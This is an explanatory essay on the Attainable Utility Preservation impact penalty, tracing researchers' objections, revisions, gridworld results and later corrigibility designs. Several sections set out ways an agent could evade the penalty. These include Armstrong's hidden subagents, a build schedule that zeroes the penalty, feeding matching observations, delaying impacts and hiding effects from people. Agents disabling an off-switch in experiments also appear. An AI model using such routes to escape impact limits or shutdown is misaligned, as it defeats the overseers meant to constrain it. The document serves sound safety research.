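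Turner expected AUP agents to prevent disasters that did not threaten the agents themselves. Filan objected that people have some control over an agent, so whether they survive affects what it can achieve, and saving them would incur a penalty. Turner conceded this for disasters large enough to affect the agent in this way, but had been thinking of remote, local ones. Turner also did not think a low-impact agent should be used to protect humanity. Turner preferred to use one as a technical oracle, a system that answers questions and could help people design another agent for that job. Filan had hoped to use impact measures far more widely, wherever a badly written goal might lead to extreme behavior.

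AUP's moving baseline also makes the agent treat the results of an accident as the new normal. Turner thought this was right, because an agent that has just made a serious mistake should let people clean up rather than trust its faulty model again. Filan agreed for cases where people were already moving to shut the agent down, but not for an earthquake that the agent had predicted correctly. His objection was to AUP's choice of baseline and would not apply to every impact measure. He noted that agents under measures with a fixed starting point tend to correct such deviations, though they can also have reasons to offset their useful work.

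### Playing Go against a friend

Filan also objected that AUP does not measure the ability to achieve goals in the ordinary sense. The formula scores only the actions and observations from the present step onward, as in Shah's example of the jumping jacks. Filan imagined an agent whose auxiliary goal is to beat his friend Rohin in an online game of Go. At the start, the agent secretly and permanently replaces Rohin with GNU Go, a simple program, but the screen still displays "Rohin".

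The agent can no longer beat Rohin, so it can no longer achieve this goal. But a record that begins after the swap looks like an ordinary game against Rohin, and a win still receives the full score, so AUP measures no loss.

Turner replied that the utility function did not depend on the opponent's identity before the swap either, so it was inconsistent to demand that it do so afterwards. Filan then supposed that it did depend on the name on the screen, which the swap had made unreliable, so that the swap could be detected from the full record but not from the later part alone. Turner attributed the problem to a separate flaw in how the formula counted the last step, and promised to fix both the flaw and the example.

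Filan's example shows that Turner's description of AUP was broader than the formula. An agent can destroy something that a goal is about without changing what the agent later observes. This matters less if AUP is only supposed to detect large changes in power, since replacing one Go player gives the agent very little power.

### Air molecules and slow catastrophes

In April 2019 Turner opened a thread asking why researchers were pessimistic about impact measures. Barnett later called the thread the most comprehensive collection of the community's critiques.

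Krakovna's greatest concern was that a value-agnostic measure would mostly track things nobody cares about. If the auxiliary goals are random, most of the differences between outcomes might come from details such as the positions of air molecules. Filan similarly worried about effects like those of turning on a computer, which warms the air and changes the weather, so that people meet at different times and have different children. To ignore such effects, a measure would need to describe the world in nearly the terms that people use. Filan suspected that this would take about as much human input as value learning, in which case designers could use value learning instead.

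Turner answered that AUP does not compare states of the world, and that in its general form, goals are defined over the agent's observations. The penalty should therefore detect gains in power without a humanlike description of the world. When Turner asked about using only the goal of being switched on, Krakovna agreed that her objection about air molecules did not apply to it. The objection remains serious for random goals defined over detailed states, especially if the measure is meant to protect vases as well as prevent takeovers.

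The AI safety researcher Wei Dai argued that the goal of AUP had narrowed from avoiding negative side effects to avoiding catastrophic ones. If so, an AI that relied on AUP would be unsafe to use for ordinary purposes, such as inventing a better widget, because it might still do a lot of harm. Shah thought that AUP would block most interesting plans, useful and catastrophic alike. If designers relaxed it enough to allow the useful plans, he expected it to allow the catastrophic ones too.

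An argument by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, also came up in the thread. Christiano thought the most likely bad outcome was that AI would make the world change faster and faster until people no longer understood or steered it. If people want AI to help them with a complicated and rapidly changing world, he asked, in what sense does the bad outcome involve more impact than the good one? Turner replied that limits on each agent could slow the whole process and prevent surprising gains in any one agent's abilities. Christiano's argument is an objection to impact measures in general, and it is the most realistic reply to Turner's request for an example of a low-impact catastrophe, because no single action needs to be large.

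### The bucket of water

In Armstrong's bucket example, a robot's fastest route across a shallow pool involves kicking a bucket of water into it. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. If people only want a bucketful of water, the robot can refill the bucket. If they need that balance of salts for an industrial process, restoring it takes a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath someone's husband took before he died, nothing can restore it.

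Turner thought this was the wrong way to look at impact. AUP is not concerned with literal reversibility, and a reasonably farsighted agent would walk around the bucket. Armstrong added that avoiding the bucket is not a general solution, because almost every action does irreparable harm according to some conceivable goal, and an agent that avoided all such harm would do nothing. He thought that the robot must sometimes kick the bucket and that only human preferences determine when.

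One commenter suggested that AUP might handle part of this without knowing anyone's preferences. Replacing an expensive mixture of salts uses up resources that would help with many goals, so spilling it should incur a larger penalty than spilling tap water. That could work for the industrial water but not for the bathwater, which is useful for almost nothing and matters only because of what it means to one person.

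Krakovna proposed adjusting the penalty's weight to the importance of the task, so that a robot on its way to put out a fire would kick the bucket out of its way. She added that designers could give more weight to the auxiliary goals that matter to people. She did not think a measure had to be value-agnostic, so long as it needed less information about preferences than value learning in general. Armstrong fully agreed. He had argued only that low impact requires some human preferences, not all of them.

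The bucket example shows that no value-agnostic measure can make every ordinary choice correctly, but not that such a measure must miss a catastrophe, and Turner increasingly cared about avoiding catastrophes. In the 2019 comments on Barnett's post, Turner called Shah's three requirements "about right". But in a September 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner still described the original idea as an agent that could preserve its ability to pursue the true human goal without knowing what that goal was.

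Krakovna agreed with Shah on AXRP that year, though she was not sure how much she liked the bucket example. Filan had argued in the same conversation that a butterfly's wingbeat should not count as a side effect, even though it may change all of next year's weather, but that deliberately steering a hurricane into a major city should. Krakovna suggested building human preferences into a measure's description of the world or into its weights for different options.

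In the 2019 thread, she had already mentioned a method called RLSP, which infers such preferences from the state in which the agent finds the world, without asking anyone. If a vase is still intact in a room that people use every day, they have probably been taking care not to break it.

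## Could an agent get around the penalty, and what did Turner change?

Armstrong doubted that the penalty would restrain the agent, which the complaints about usefulness had taken for granted. He thought an agent could build a subagent (a second agent that acts on its behalf) and leave the forbidden work to it. Commenting on the September 2018 post, he suggested that the subagent could pursue the first agent's task while deliberately keeping the first agent's penalty low. Turner replied that building a powerful new agent must change what the builder can achieve, because the builder gains power if it can take control of the new agent and is hindered if it can't. Armstrong then set out his objection as a mathematical argument.

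### A subagent that leaves no trace

Suppose the agent has two actions besides the null action. "Idle" has the same effect as the null action. "Launch" creates a powerful subagent if the agent takes it on the first turn. The subagent does everything it can for the first agent's task, as long as the first agent still observes exactly what it would have observed if it had done nothing.

The auxiliary goals in the 2018 formula score only actions and observations. Take any of these goals and swap "idle" and "launch" wherever they occur as the first action. The result is another goal, with a description of nearly the same length and therefore nearly the same weight. For example, a goal that rewards idling and then seeing a green light has a twin that rewards launching and then seeing a green light. The green light is equally likely either way, so launching changes the attainability of the first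 goal exactly as much as idling changes that of its twin. The formula adds up all the goals, twins included, so

Penalty(launch) ≈ Penalty(idle).

By this measure, almost the most disruptive thing the agent could do costs about the same as doing nothing under another name.

Armstrong admitted to "a slight cheat". The agent's task is also a score for actions and observations, so it is unclear what the subagent gains by making paperclips that the agent never sees. He answered that the task could be to maximize the agent's best guess of how many paperclips exist, which goes up because the agent knows it launched the subagent. Designers could restrict the auxiliary goals to ones that track the real world, and the penalty would then register the subagent. But they would have to choose those goals by what matters in the world, much as an earlier proposal of Armstrong's relied on a very long list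 of important variables, and Turner had hoped to avoid any such list.

Armstrong also gave a converse case, in which a trivial change gets a large penalty. A device called a scrambler sits between the agent and the world and relabels the agent's actions by a fixed rule that depends on the history. The agent knows the rule, so it can still do anything it could do before. Armstrong compared this to translating its actions into another language. But the penalty is calculated as if the agent repeatedly chose the null action, and the scrambler turns those choices into an erratic series of real actions. Switching it on therefore counts as a huge impact.

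Turner thought the large penalty was correct, because the agent would have lost the ability to carry out its programmed "do nothing" plan. A scrambler that relabeled only the other actions would incur almost no penalty. Armstrong accepted this and agreed that the case would probably not cause bad behavior, though he still thought it showed that the formula measured something slightly different from impact.

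### Intent verification

Turner recognized the subagent scheme. The 2018 post describes a similar trick, in which the agent builds a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and feeds it matching observations, so that its attainable utilities appear unchanged. Turner also lists delaying an impact until after the epoch ends and hiding the agent's effects from people who might react to them. In each case, the agent does something that reduces the penalty but doesn't help with its task.

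Turner's remedy was a rule called intent verification. Before each action, the agent calculates the best task score it could still expect by the end of the epoch. If the action does not make this score strictly higher than doing nothing would, the action receives a penalty of 1.01, which rules it out. This version assumes that each action is very small. For larger actions, such as going to the store to buy food, Turner suggested letting the agent choose only between doing nothing and whatever is best for its task. The agent would follow the most ambitious plan available until the next step had too much impact, and then stop.

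Turner argued that both versions block the subagent. Building it takes many small steps, some of which would not advance the task. If the agent can launch it in a single large action, the rule excludes that action because taking over the world directly would maximize the task more efficiently. Direct takeover is the best action for the task, but the ordinary penalty excludes it.

Armstrong asked how the rule could tell an agent that honestly limits its impact from one that unleashes a subagent, since neither does the best it can for its task. He argued that a restrained plan, if divided finely enough, will include steps that set the task back. Turner disagreed, because many modest actions are still better than doing nothing. For example, making one paperclip is better than making none, and an agent that takes care not to crush a baby is less likely to be switched off.

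Armstrong replied with the example of a paperclip machine that asks how many paperclips to make. The agent enters 1, and the machine asks whether it is sure it doesn't want more. Confirming is a bad move for an agent that wants paperclips, but a low-impact agent has to do it. This is a serious problem for intent verification, which judges each step by how well the agent could do if it then pursued its goal as hard as it could. A step that commits the agent to stopping early will often fail that test. Turner acknowledged that intent verification might be too strict and left open how far it could be relaxed. He also pointed out that nobody had yet found a way around it.

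Another commenter pointed out that the rule could make an agent delay its task in a predictable world. If the agent can finish equally well later, the first step doesn't strictly improve its prospects, so the rule forbids that step until the last moment at which the plan can still succeed. With the 100-year epoch in Turner's example, the wait could last most of a century. Turner agreed that agents would delay in such worlds but did not expect such worlds to be common.

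### A simpler formula

Turner came to think that the first post had covered too much too quickly and that few readers had grasped its central idea. In December 2018, *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation* introduced a paper with a much shorter formula. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) developed this work for publication in *Conservative Agency*, which appeared at a conference on AI, ethics and society in 2020.

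The agent in the paper can see the complete state of its world, s. Its designers give it a reward function R for its task and a finite set of auxiliary reward functions. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect from the i-th auxiliary function if it took action a and then pursued that function as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. The agent then maximizes

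R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The top of the fraction is the familiar penalty. The bottom is the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. Dividing by this total keeps the penalty from depending on the size of the rewards. The designers choose λ, and a larger value makes the agent more cautious.

Most of the 2018 design is gone, including the sum over all computable goals, the weighting by simplicity, the epochs and the running total of past penalties. Designers can still scale the penalty by the penalty for some mild action, as with the paperclip device, but they don't have to. Intent verification is also gone, and nothing replaces it. Armstrong's twin goals cause no trouble in this setting, but only because the agent sees everything, so a subagent cannot hide its work.

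Q-values were already standard in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. Turner had taken the 2018 formula from AIXI and did not notice for several months that it resembled Q-values. The resemblance made the method much easier to test, because an agent can learn Q-values by trial and error. Turner and colleagues proved that the learned AUP values converge with enough training, but the proof does not establish whether the resulting behavior is safe.

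### What each part of the formula does

The paper uses five gridworlds. Three closely follow worlds from 2018: Options (the block and the corner), Correction (the off-switch) and Offset (the vase on the conveyor belt). The other two are Damage, where the agent should not bump into a pacing person, and Interference, where it should not stop a pallet on its way to a person.

The agent had 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. It explored at random for 4,000 episodes, then mostly followed what it had learned for 2,000 more. With λ set to 0.67, the main version of AUP used the resulting Q-values and a perfect model to plan nine steps ahead. The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time and also tested relative reachability and an ordinary agent.

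| Agent | Difference from the main version | Worlds it failed |
|---|---|---|
| AUP | None | None |
| Model-free AUP | Does not plan, and compares only one step of waiting | Correction |
| Decrease AUP | Penalizes only losses of ability | Correction |
| Starting state AUP | Compares with the state at the start | Correction, Interference |
| Inaction AUP | Compares with never having acted at all | Offset |
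| Relative reachability | Penalizes only lost access to states, compared with never having acted | Correction, Offset |
| Ordinary agent | No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

Decrease AUP differs from the main version only in that it penalizes losses but not gains, so its result is the best evidence for penalizing both. Inaction AUP used the older baseline, and its agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. This failure supports comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

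Like the learning agent of 2018, Model-free AUP failed Correction because it compared each action with only one step of waiting. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives 1 point for every step the agent is on. With the paper's discount of 0.996 per step, the agent can expect 250 points if it disables the switch now. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch afterwards, so it expects 249. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with being shut down.

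A larger λ would solve this, but the agent would then never finish any task in which reaching the goal ends the episode. Model-free AUP left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. Ending the episode reduces every auxiliary Q-value to zero, so the scaled penalty for finishing is exactly λ, which at that setting is more than the reward of 1.

Five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect, and none of the 30 had to resemble "don't break things". The researchers took this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. Turner told AXRP in 2021 that there had been no formal explanation for this at the time, and that the search for one led to work on why agents seek power.

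The comparison with relative reachability is weaker evidence for AUP than it looks in the table. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also penalized gains. AUP's clearer advantage is that it is easier to compute, because it needs only a few Q-functions, while relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states.

That saving made the 2020 Game of Life experiments possible. Turner and colleagues tested AUP on four tasks from the SafeLife test suite. The AUP agent caused 28% to about 75% as many side effects as an ordinary agent. It earned at least as much reward on three of the tasks and less on the fourth.

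### Penalizing the agent's own success

Turner reassessed the original post in LessWrong's later review of posts from 2018. He wrote that it had not communicated the key insights well and that an update would turn into a rehash of *Reframing Impact*, the sequence he was then writing. He now saw the pursuit of power as the worst part of goal-directed behavior and wanted to penalize an agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. He thought some equation would do exactly this but was "not totally sure".

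*Reframing Impact* separates this idea from any formula for it. Turner considered the idea a solution to impact measurement if, as he conjectured in the sequence, badly specified goals lead to catastrophe because they give agents a reason to seek power. The remaining difficulty was writing an equation that a very capable agent could not exploit.

Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, as Turner had suggested in 2018. The agent could build a machine that restrains it whenever it starts pursuing survival for its own sake. It could then gain as much power as it liked without changing its measured ability to survive. Turner responded by returning to another suggestion from 2018, making the agent's own reward the auxiliary goal. An agent seeks power to earn more reward, so if the penalty measures its ability to earn that reward, it can't hide the increase without giving up the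 benefit.

This required other changes. Turner removed the immediate reward from the comparison, because otherwise the agent would pay a penalty simply for doing its job. He also stopped penalizing decreases, since a modest plan often leaves the agent less able to maximize its reward. Finally, he changed the scaling so that the penalty would not shrink as the agent became more powerful. If V(s) is the most reward the agent could expect from state s onwards, the new penalty is

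λ × max(E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅)),

where s′ is the next state if the agent acts and s″ is the next state if it does nothing. The bottom of the fraction is what the agent would lose by waiting one step. If it would lose nothing, it does nothing.

In Correction, the model-free agent had disabled its switch at any λ up to 1. With the new penalty, it did so only up to 0.125 and was no longer penalized for finishing the level. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger noticed that the new penalty doesn't cover reward the agent can collect in a single step, so the design is safe only if collecting such reward is safe.

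### The subagent returns

While Turner was still writing the sequence, Armstrong published a new version of his objection for agents that see everything. In his example, a robot has to reach a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Squares along the wall would give it the ability to teleport anywhere. Its auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that it can reach only by teleporting, so moving towards or away from the nearest square changes an attainable utility. The penalty works at first, and the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from a teleporting square.

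Suppose the robot builds a subagent from nearby materials. The robot stays two moves from a teleporting square while it builds, so building incurs no penalty. It then does nothing forever, which is never penalized, while the subagent walks to the nearest teleporting square, gains the power to teleport and presses the blue button. If the subagent's new power might raise the robot's chances of reaching the red button, the subagent can commit to helping or hindering the robot exactly enough to keep those chances the same.

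One reviewer wondered whether such a commitment would constrain the subagent. Armstrong thought it would, but only mildly. The subagent has the same goal as the robot, including the penalty, but the penalty refers to the robot's abilities, not the subagent's. In 2018 Turner had written that creating a high-impact successor is about as impactful as being one. Armstrong's example is a clear counterexample to that claim for the formulas Turner had published.

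Turner hoped that penalizing the agent's ability to earn its own reward would remove the problem, but Armstrong extended the argument to that version, using a difficulty that the commenter Ofer had raised. The agent programs the subagent with a schedule. If the subagent is finished on time, it holds the agent back for one turn and then starts maximizing the reward. If it is finished a turn late, it starts maximizing immediately. Working and pausing therefore lead to the same expected reward on every turn of construction, so the penalty is zero. It stays at zero once the subagent is running, because the agent then does nothing.

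Armstrong traced both cases to the same cause. AUP judges an agent by what it could do, so an agent that can restrict its own future actions can change the measurement. An ordinary reward function gives an agent no reason to restrict itself in this way. Turner basically agreed and called this the main open challenge in impact measurement. But earlier objections that supposedly doomed AUP had turned out to be fixable design flaws, and he expected the same of this one. The objection had survived many revisions, but he took that as only weak evidence that it was different from the earlier ones. That seems too generous to AUP, because this objection concerns the comparison with doing nothing, which every version of the formula had kept.

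### Turner's later judgments

When Turner finished *Reframing Impact* in 2020, he estimated a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists. He also estimated a 65% chance that, for agents less capable than humans, some version of AUP would solve the side-effect problem across a very wide range of real tasks.

By the 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner was less excited about impact measures for highly advanced AI. Even if designers had a dial that set exactly how much impact a system could have, competition would push companies to turn it up, and some would turn it too far. An impact measure also doesn't ensure that a trained system adopts the goal its designers intended. Turner had also come to doubt that maximizing an objective was a good way to describe what people want from such a system.

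Filan pressed Turner on the null action in the same interview. In a variant of Krakovna's door example, the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The broken vase is part of the baseline, so AUP penalizes closing the door. Turner said that the baseline was meant to let people respond to what the agent does, but that it does not distinguish a person's response from the wind. He did not know how to fix this while still allowing for people's responses. Some environments have no null action, and an agent that must quickly make an irreversible choice cannot wait for instructions.

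Turner's website now has a more basic warning above the 2018 post and the later ones. In it, he calls treating reward functions as goals a misconception that can seriously damage people's understanding of AI. On this view, reward shapes a system during training, and the trained system need not have reward as its goal. The criticism does not affect the calculations for an agent that explicitly plans to maximize a formula, but it means that training a neural network with the AUP penalty would not necessarily produce a network that tries to keep the penalty low.

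### Recent uses

Researchers have since used AUP as part of larger designs. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The fourth uses a version of AUP. The first two protect human control directly, so Nayebi's design, unlike Turner's, does not rely on the penalty to make the agent accept shutdown.

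Nayebi's penalty also differs from Turner's in using a set of scores for the state of the world, such as whether the off-switch works. It averages how much the agent's expectation of each score changes after the agent acts, while Turner's penalty depends on how well the agent could pursue each goal from then on. An agent that gained power without yet using it could therefore escape Nayebi's penalty, unless the designers included a score that tracks power.

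Nayebi requires every subagent to inherit all five objectives, and proves that the chance of a safety violation stays bounded if the agent learns the objectives accurately enough and plans well enough. The inheritance requirement rules out Armstrong's loophole by assumption, so the penalty does not have to deter the agent from building an unrestricted subagent. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one whose objectives an attacker has overwritten, will ever break the rules. According to Nayebi, the low-impact signal works for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data.

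In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the form of Turner's penalty but replace the attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers. They also adjust the penalty's strength automatically as the system runs.
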